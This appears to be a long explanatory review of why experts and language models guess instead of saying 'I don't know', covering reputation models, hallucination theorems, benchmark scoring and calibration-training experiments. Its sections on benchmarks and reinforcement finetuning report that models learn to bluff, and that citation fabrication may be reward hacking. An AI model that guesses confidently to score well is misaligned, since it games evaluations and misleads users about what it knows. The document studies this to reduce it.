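*Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020) shows that the answerability check can also backfire. Suppose 90% of scientists are competent and 75% of questions are answerable. For all scientists to be honest, they must care about the decision 1.9 times as much as their reputation if there is no check, 1.2 times as much if the prediction is checked, and 3.3 times as much if answerability is checked. The last figure is the highest because the check has a 75% chance of exposing an incompetent scientist who admits ignorance. Competent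 scientists can still safely admit ignorance under the answerability check. With no check, or a check only on the prediction, nobody admits ignorance until scientists care enough about the decision for all of them to be honest.

### What the result takes for granted

Checking difficulty alone deters guesses only if some questions are impossible, not merely difficult. If competent scientists could sometimes solve the hardest questions, a definite answer to one of them would suggest skill instead of bluffing. Backus and Little find that checking both the difficulty and the prediction can still work in that case. But when they let competence and difficulty vary continuously, complete honesty requires that between a fifth and a half of all questions be impossible for every expert, even with both checks. The exact share depends on how easy it is to guess the right answer.

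In the model, every scientist can also tell exactly what he knows from what he doesn't, so nobody is overconfident. Those who guess do so to protect their reputation. Training them to recognize what they don't know would therefore not help, just as a better check of whether a question can be answered would not help people who sincerely believe their wrong answers. The two problems look the same to a listener because both produce confident mistakes.

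### Advice for decision-makers

Backus and Little advise decision-makers to find out whether their questions could have been answered. They can consult several experts, use peer review, or employ someone who knows enough about research methods to judge what the evidence could show. Sometimes the answer becomes clear afterward, as when something nobody could have foreseen decides an extremely close election. In the 2018 version of their paper, Backus and Little recommend putting experts in charge of other experts, particularly where questions are difficult, and note that technology companies have hired academic economists to lead research labs.

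They also suggest giving different experts different questions and incentives. Rewarding some for correct predictions encourages them to gather information and set aside their biases, but may also encourage guessing. Another expert could receive a flat fee for a single job, which leaves less reason to bluff but has other drawbacks. A third could say whether the evidence is solid, without having to say what the truth is.

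### Other theories and a laboratory test

*Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models a different distortion, in which an adviser who could tell a patient to seek treatment only if certain symptoms appear may give a blanket recommendation instead. Stating the conditions would let the patient learn more about the adviser's competence, so an adviser who fears losing reputation more than he values gaining it prefers to leave them out, whether he is competent or not. The author says the conclusions differ from Backus and Little's because the paper defines competence differently.

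Reputation can also make experts too cautious. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), experts become less willing to recommend risky options as their standing rises, because a failure then hurts their reputation more than a success helps it. Experts who worry about their reputation may therefore withhold good advice as well as bluff.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the broader idea that people misreport what they know to look well informed. A reporter drew a ball from one of two urns, without knowing which, and had to predict the colour of its hidden core. The reporter saw only the ball's coloured shell, which always matched the core in one urn and revealed nothing about it in the other. After the reporter gave a colour to an evaluator, the evaluator saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative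 urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

Blue cores were more common than orange ones, so reporters who saw an orange shell might be tempted to say "blue". When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core, and a reporter could benefit from being honest. When 80% were blue, the chance was only 43%, and a reporter whose evaluator expected honesty did better by lying. Participants reported more honestly when 60% were blue, as the theory predicts, but they often misreported even then. They learned to be honest in the 60% case only when they faced a computer that took every report at face value.

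The experiment supports the premise that people distort reports to protect their reputation. It doesn't test Backus and Little's remedy, because reporters didn't know whether they were well informed, couldn't say "I don't know", and faced evaluators who checked only the colour of the core.

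## Why language models guess when they do not know

The experts in Backus and Little's model guess because admitting ignorance would make them look incompetent. Language models also guess, though they have no careers to protect. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, attribute this to two stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes some errors even if all its training text is true. Later training leaves much of the guessing in place because the most prominent tests reward it.

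### Writing text and judging text

Kalai and colleagues first compare writing a valid reply with judging whether a given reply is valid. They prove that writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes valid replies could also be used to judge them.

The judging task is a thought experiment. Half of its texts are valid and occur as often as they do in the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is then

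generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − two corrections

The factor of two comes from linking each kind of judging mistake to what the model writes. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the judging error rate. The judge can also reject valid texts because the model gives each of them a low probability. A calibrated model still writes low-probability texts as often, in total, as they occur in the training text. If only a few of these texts are valid, most of the low-probability texts the model writes must be false.

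The first correction is the number of valid texts divided by the number of falsehoods, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second is the model's miscalibration. The model is calibrated in this sense if the share of its output above the threshold matches the share of training text above it, regardless of how confident the model says it is. Pretraining tends to close any gap between these shares. If the model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining keeps making such improvements.

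Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. A model that has learned only what dates look like gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. When used to judge answers, it rejects every date, including the right one, and so gets half the test wrong. The theorem doubles this 50% error rate to 100%, then subtracts two corrections. The first is about half a percentage point, because there are two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, and the second is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of about 99.5%, and the actual rate for a date picked at random is 99.7%.

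The theorem also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one D.

### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must either find the date in the training text or guess. To estimate how many birthdays the training text lacks, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly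 once, about 20% of the birthdays mentioned in more text of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated pretrained model gets nearly all of these wrong, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays overall.

The model may have memorized the facts that appeared once, so its errors need not fall on them. Those facts only indicate how many others are missing. Country capitals appear often in the training text, and almost none are seen only once, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. It does not predict how often models will be wrong, but in practice they rarely get capitals wrong.

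The exact bound for birthdays is 20% minus three amounts: half a percentage point because a guess is occasionally right, the model's miscalibration, and an allowance for chance. By the paper's formula, this allowance is about 12 points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

Cleaner data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the training text contains no errors. Adding "I don't know" replies to the text does not remove the problem either. Suppose that when the text discusses the birthdays of a certain kind of person, it gives a date 70% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time. A calibrated model asked about a new person of this kind copies those proportions, so it invents a date 70% of the time. The people who wrote the dates presumably knew them, but the model imitates their answers without having their information. Kalai and colleagues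 point out in their proof that training can't depend on an answer that was not in the training text, so the right date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training.

A model could avoid every error by always saying "I don't know", or by answering from a fixed database and abstaining on everything else. But such a model would imitate the training text poorly, and the goal of pretraining is to imitate it well. This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

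### How far the theorem reaches

The result on birthdays assumes that each question has one right answer, that the answer is random, and that questions to the model resemble those in its training text. Real facts are often less arbitrary. Under the theorem, a long biography with one wrong date also counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the assumptions behind an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. That version left out both questions and abstentions. It defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text might contain, so if a model trained on Wikipedia produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, the statement would count as a hallucination. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under its basic assumptions, the bound no longer guarantees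 any hallucination once the training text is large enough, which might suggest that more data could cure hallucination.

Das and Srivastava replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under the same assumptions about facts, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. This fits the error-free models described above, which repeat what they have stored or abstain.

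Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that generate film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year), choosing each item based only on the item before it. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false records stayed well below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once.

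They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% without raising the error rate on direct questions. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced doubtful ones less often. In two of the other models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The experiments support the predicted direction, but they used only small models and invented facts. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

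The birthday result explains fabricated references less easily. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' reference lists, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument, deriving hallucination from limited storage space.

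### Why later training can leave the guessing in place

Later training can teach a model to abstain where the pretrained model would have guessed, and this does reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't reduce it further because developers judge their models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. On this measure, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice. Better search tools would not change this, because models would still be unable to find answers to some questions.

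In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks used in popular public rankings of models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA, a multiple-choice science test; SWE-bench, in which a model's repair to a computer program either passes the tests or fails; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. But the grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

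Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. The larger collections behind the leaderboards include some tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. In one, the model must answer whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, but the story doesn't contain enough information to tell. But developers advertise their models with the prominent benchmarks. Google, for instance, reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on several of the ten.

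Rankings by accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On the 4,326 factual questions described earlier, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

The same scoring can also discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on four leading models. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

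| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check withheld wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. For GPT-5, selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answers, fell from about 47% to 25%. Yet all four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers.

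### Do benchmarks cause guessing or only reward it?

Benchmarks make models guess only if developers choose training methods by benchmark scores and those methods increase guessing. A proof that guessing earns the best score doesn't establish either condition. In OpenAI's online summary, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing, but they don't claim that evaluations directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released after o4-mini, is less accurate on such questions but makes fewer errors, so at least one developer has accepted that tradeoff.

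Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide better evidence that rewards during training can cause guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, often because necessary information was missing. All four abstained less often than before training. One model's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on those, the same model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems in the test.

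The comparison changes only the training questions and the rewarded reply, so it shows that this kind of training can suppress or restore abstention, but not how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from it. Noticing that a problem lacks a number is also a different skill from noticing that one has forgotten a date.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in models that others had already trained. Across twelve versions of openly available models, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the later versions but not in the original base models. This would be expected if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest,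 and it did not. The later versions might instead have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

Experiments with small models therefore support the claim that how models are rewarded affects whether they guess. Companies' incentives make it plausible that public leaderboards influence the rewards they use, but this influence has not been measured.

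### Signs of not knowing inside a model

A model can abstain selectively only if something inside it distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a signal in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied its features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept.

Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when it was prompted without the usual chat format. The theory predicts that pretraining will produce this kind of guess. When Haiku was asked the same question as a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features,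 and the model replies "basketball".

To test this account, the researchers changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening them sometimes made the model answer the Jordan question with words such as "underspecified" instead of "basketball."

The mechanism also suggests why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Apparently, the familiar name led the model to answer even though it lacked the relevant information.

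This is evidence that the model has some internal way of telling what it knows from what it does not, and that this method can be crude. The evidence comes from a handful of questions to one model, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their work also does not show whether benchmarks caused the errors.

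*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on abstention inside models and distinguishes abstention due to missing knowledge from abstention over ambiguous questions and harmful requests. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces the choice between answering and abstaining to particular internal components. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), strengthening an "unknown entity" feature raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that feature to abstain.

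### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and blame the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer can only continue text using statistical associations between words, and has no internal state that represents knowing or not knowing. Rewarding "I don't know" would therefore train it to produce the phrase in certain contexts, but not to determine when the phrase is appropriate. Their evidence comes from their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

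Part of this criticism is misdirected, since Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining and use incentives to explain why it persists. The Oracle experiments show that an outside check can work, but not that it is the only thing that can. The claim that a transformer has no internal sign of not knowing is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic experiments, in which changing a few features made a model invent an answer instead of admitting it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues answer the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model can do this only if it has a usable signal of its uncertainty, and in the Karpathy example that signal failed.

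A weaker form of the objection still holds, because penalizing errors doesn't help a model tell which of its answers are right. If the model can only go by whether a name looks familiar, the penalty may make it abstain more often about unfamiliar people while it continues to invent papers by famous ones.

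## Experiments that train people to match confidence to accuracy

A penalty for errors gives people a reason to hold back doubtful answers, but they still have to work out which answers are doubtful. Psychologists have tried to train that judgement since at least the 1950s. In *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team says people can build calibration the way they build physical fitness, through habit, feedback and repetition. In experiments, training often makes people less overconfident, but there is much less evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

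Most of these experiments use performance feedback, which shows people how well their confidence has matched their accuracy over many answers. It differs from outcome feedback, which shows only whether a particular answer was right.

### Feedback after every 200 questions

In the best-known experiment, published in 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 12 people 11 training sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. According to Stone and Opel, each participant discussed their results with a researcher for five to ten minutes after every session. They received a Brier score, measures of calibration and overconfidence, and a calibration graph, which plots the share of right answers at each stated probability. An overconfident person might see that only 75% of the answers they gave at 90% confidence were right.

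Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. The calibration score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the matching shares of right answers, fell from 0.015 to 0.005. In square-root terms, the typical gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 7. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that one intensive session was enough.

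Koriat and colleagues think the participants learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported, such as writing 80% where they would once have written 90%. The speed of the improvement also suggests this. Such an adjustment doesn't change which answers a person trusts most, and the training did not improve discrimination. The improvement also did not carry over to tasks that used the same answer format but different content.

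Benson and Önkal found the same pattern in 1992 with people who forecast football games. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but left discrimination, the ability to separate likely winners from likely losers, unchanged. Another group received feedback on its discrimination scores and did not improve on any measure.

An earlier study by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found the reverse, that feedback improved discrimination but did not change calibration. Stone and Opel doubt this result. Participants had to produce their own answers, and the researchers dropped the questions that participants left blank, more than a third of the total. The feedback may also have led participants to use more of the probability scale, which raises the usual discrimination score even if their insight has not improved.

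### A retest months later

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested some of their trained participants three months to a year after they finished, in one of the few checks on whether the training lasts. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares 15 of these people with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 questions about which place had more people, which city was farther away or which historical event came first.

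The researchers classified the questions as easy or hard before anyone answered. If one city has ten times as many people as another, it should be easy to say which is larger, and if the populations are nearly equal it should be hard. This let them calculate each person's sensitivity to difficulty:

sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

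A value of 1 means that average confidence rises exactly as much as accuracy, and a value of 0 means that average confidence doesn't change.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given at 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Right among those | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

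The trained people were better calibrated than either of the other groups. Per 500 questions, the untrained group gave about 17 wrong answers at 100% confidence, compared with about 2 for the trained group. But the trained group also gave far fewer right answers at 100% confidence, about 46 compared with 95, so much of the difference could come from caution.

Trained people were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people. Across all participants, accuracy was about 24 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, but at a sensitivity of 0.30, average confidence would be only about 7 points higher. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff remarked that nobody had yet improved sensitivity to difficulty.

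They also offered a less flattering explanation for the trained group's good calibration. Because of the hard-easy effect, every group has some level of difficulty at which it is neither overconfident nor underconfident. For the trained group, that was a test on which they would get about 63% right. They got 67% right on this test, the same as in their last round of training. "They were just lucky", the researchers suggested, to get a test about as difficult as the one they had practised on. The comparison is also weaker because the untrained people came from a state employment office, and only the other two groups were told to be as well calibrated as possible.

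All eight researchers were underconfident overall, although they were the most sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff believed that the researchers had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected.

### Teaching confidence and teaching the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination need different training. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art and showed them slides of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods, such as the Renaissance and Impressionism. They judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and then judged 100 new slides. In each round, half the slides had proved hard and half easy in an earlier test on other students. This let Stone and Opel distinguish real gains in calibration from the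 hard-easy effect.

The first group, of 29 students, received performance feedback. An experimenter spent two to five minutes going through each student's calibration graph and, where appropriate, advised them to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group of 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, with a handout and a practice quiz. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. All three groups had heard a short explanation of calibration before the first round, so the comparison group had also received some instruction.

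| Training | Slides | Overconfidence, in points | Discrimination index | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Neither | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Art history lecture | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
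| Neither | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about 8 points, compared with 2 points in the untrained group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. On the easy slides, it left students slightly underconfident, and they did not improve reliably more than the untrained group. Feedback did not improve discrimination on either set. Students who received it had mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, and most of their judgements lay between 30% and 70%.

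The lecture had nearly the opposite effect. Discrimination on the hard slides rose sharply, along with the number of right answers. On the easy slides the untrained group also improved, perhaps through practice, so the lecture's advantage there was not significant. But the students who heard the lecture became more overconfident on the easy slides, where their average confidence rose from about 78% to 92% while their accuracy rose only from 74% to 81%. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students reasonably but wrongly assumed they could now classify almost everything.

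More information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, clinical psychologists and students read about a man named Joseph Kidd in stages and answered difficult questions about him. As they read more, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely changed. Unlike Oskamp's participants, the art students did learn something useful, but they were still overconfident.

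Both kinds of training lowered the average Brier score on hard slides, though by different routes. The score breaks down into

Brier score = variability + calibration score − discrimination index

where variability depends only on how often the later period is correct, which the student can't control. Performance feedback worked through the calibration score, and the lecture worked through the discrimination index. The lecture lowered the Brier score by 0.054 and the feedback lowered it by 0.039, compared with 0.013 without training. Only the lecture group improved significantly more than the untrained group. By this overall measure, the students who had become more overconfident had still gained at least as much as those who had become less so.

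The discrimination index measures how well students' stated probabilities separate later works from earlier ones, which is slightly different from separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a student gives half the slides a 75% chance of being from the later period and the rest a 25% chance, and picks the right period three times in four. The index counts this as good discrimination, even though the student is 75% confident in every answer and so gives no sign of which ones are likely to be wrong. The lecture group's gain may therefore reflect knowledge of art rather than insight into their own mistakes. The lack of a gain after performance feedback is still informative, because getting better at spotting doubtful answers would also have raised the index.

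This matters in practice for a remedy that works on confidence alone. If the students with performance feedback had faced a penalty of three points per error, they should have answered only when more than 75% sure. Most of their judgements didn't reach that level for either period, so they would have said "I don't know" to most slides, including many easy ones they would have got right. They would have made fewer errors mainly by answering less. The lecture group would have answered many more slides, and when they gave extreme probabilities they were right about as often as the other groups. However, they would also have answered some slides because of unwarranted confidence.

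Stone and Opel conclude that training programmes should combine both kinds of feedback. This is a sensible inference, but no group received both. They also tested students immediately after training, while the students still had their graphs and notes in front of them.

Outcome feedback can raise or lower confidence. In one experiment that Stone and Opel cite, people who learned their results on five deceptively hard practice questions later became slightly underconfident, while people without this feedback stayed overconfident. In another, people became more overconfident after learning their results on a vocabulary test, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Outcome feedback may also improve discrimination in some tasks, as Baranski and Petrusic found when people received feedback after each answer on difficult perceptual comparisons.

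### Intelligence analysts who became less confident

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took an online calibration course sold by Hubbard Decision Research. The course lasts three to four hours and includes six calibration tests with feedback.

The course teaches two main techniques. In the equivalent bet test, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets for $1,000, one that wins if the answer is right and one on a wheel whose chance of winning equals the analyst's stated confidence. Someone who says 90% but would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure and should lower the figure until the two bets seem equally attractive. In a premortem, the analyst assumes that the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

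Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people, and stated their confidence in each answer. They also gave population ranges for 20 cities, and were asked to be 90% sure that each range contained the true figure. Kelly and Mandel matched the two rounds for difficulty or familiarity.

The analysts were heavily overconfident about their ranges before the course, which improved their calibration there considerably. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. These opposite errors offset each other in the average, so overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, while the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, fell only from 33 points to 19.

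If the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, they should have lowered their confidence on one task and raised it on the other, but they became less confident on both. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, even though both tasks drew on knowledge of city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident but did not make them better judges of their own knowledge.

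The first finding is more persuasive. Each round had only 20 questions per task, so one lucky guess changes a person's accuracy by 5 percentage points. This makes individual improvements noisy and any correlation between them hard to detect. The study also had no untrained group. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so the results can't show whether the change lasted.

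The bias may lie in the course itself. Kelly and Mandel note that it covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and that learners are told they will probably be overconfident and advised to start with extremely wide ranges. In a premortem, learners also consider only why an answer might be wrong, not why a hesitant answer might be right. An organisation whose staff are overconfident might still benefit, but earlier studies found that Canadian analysts' forecasts tended to be underconfident. More caution would make their reports less informative.

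A mismatch between confidence and accuracy isn't always a fault that training should correct. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) concluded that a rational person who doesn't learn the results as they go can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent. Suppose someone answers 20 questions about city sizes using a single ranking that they think has an 80% chance of being right, and that a wrong ranking would make every answer wrong. They should state 80% confidence in each answer, but they will get either all 20 right or all 20 wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the widespread findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but they suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

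### Thinking about how one could be wrong

Another approach changes how people think about each question, without giving them feedback. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people pick an answer and then look mainly for evidence in its favour. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way, then wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option before answering ten more. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. The researchers judged the improvement in calibration roughly comparable to that of the 11-session training programme.

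A second experiment, with about 200 people, tested the two kinds of reasons separately. Writing one reason for the chosen answer made no difference. Writing one reason against it improved the calibration score from 0.015 to 0.009, but overconfidence fell by only about 2 points, which could have been chance. Participants seemed to struggle to think of reasons against their own answers, and the researchers excluded 11 people from that group who wrote mostly supporting reasons. The exercise therefore helps modestly at best, and only when people follow the instructions.

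A more recent idea is to ask people how likely each possible outcome is. Someone who predicts that a football team will score 24 points, for instance, divides 100% among "6 points or fewer", "7 to 12 points" and so on. This should remind them of outcomes they had ignored. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this, because 90% ranges calculated from these probabilities were wider and contained the right answer more often than ranges people stated directly.

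Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, identified a flaw in this comparison. A person who sees eight boxes may feel obliged to put some probability in each, even for values they consider impossible. The calculated range would then widen without any change in what the person believed. The earlier experiments couldn't rule this out because they had measured confidence differently in the two groups.

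Hu and Simmons corrected the problem by asking all participants for a best guess, having only some of them fill in the boxes, and then measuring everyone's confidence in the guess the same way. They ran ten preregistered experiments. Participants predicted the results of upcoming sports games or the preferences of other participants, so nobody could look up the answers. In one experiment, they could also take a sure 20 cents or bet on their prediction for a chance to win 40 cents.

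Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm the earlier findings, but filling in the boxes usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. This held whether people made their guess before or after filling in the boxes, and regardless of how precise the question was. Three further experiments adapted the exercise to try to lower confidence, but the changes either did nothing or backfired. The last two experiments suggested that allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe, perhaps because they put most of the total around their own guess.

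This differs from writing down a reason against one's answer, which forces a person to argue the other side. It also weakens the evidence from ranges in general. In the betting experiment, people who rated themselves more confident were more willing to bet on their predictions, but the width of their 90% ranges was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet. Kelly and Mandel's analysts improved only on ranges, after a course that taught them to widen their ranges. They may have just learned how to answer that kind of question.

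Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, had earlier tried changing the form of the question. Their procedure made people compare how well they knew the answers to different questions and relied less on numbers. Apart from a few small improvements, people's confidence was much the same as in previous studies.

### Average effects and recent trials

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 35 studies of ways to help students judge their own performance on problem-solving tasks and found a small average benefit (*g* = 0.25). The statistic *g* is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.25 means that the average trained student judges their own performance more accurately than about 60% of untrained students.

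The effect is small, and it doesn't show what people learned, because a course that simply lowers everyone's confidence will produce a positive *g* if most participants start out overconfident. Kelly and Mandel's course would have counted as a large success if they had used only their range questions, and as a small failure if they had used only their true-or-false questions.

Classroom studies have the further problem that students are also learning the subject. In *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course*, 290 students who learned that people tend to overestimate themselves and practised recalling the material were better calibrated on their first exam than 251 students in another section. But they also scored higher on the exam, and the other section had a different instructor. Better results alone can reduce overconfidence, as in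 the handwriting experiment.

Shorter training has had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and their evidence comes from comparing students matched on other characteristics.

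*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes tests of about 2,000 national security officials, who shared biases widespread among the general public despite having strong reasons to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This quick improvement resembles the result of the 1980 experiment, in which one session produced almost all of the improvement. It is easier to explain as a general correction, such as avoiding extreme probabilities, than as a new ability to judge each answer.

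Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, compared two training methods over several blocks of questions and found that neither improved calibration. People in one group received a score after every question and learned at the end of each block how overconfident or underconfident they had been. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated throughout, but they did not improve more with training.

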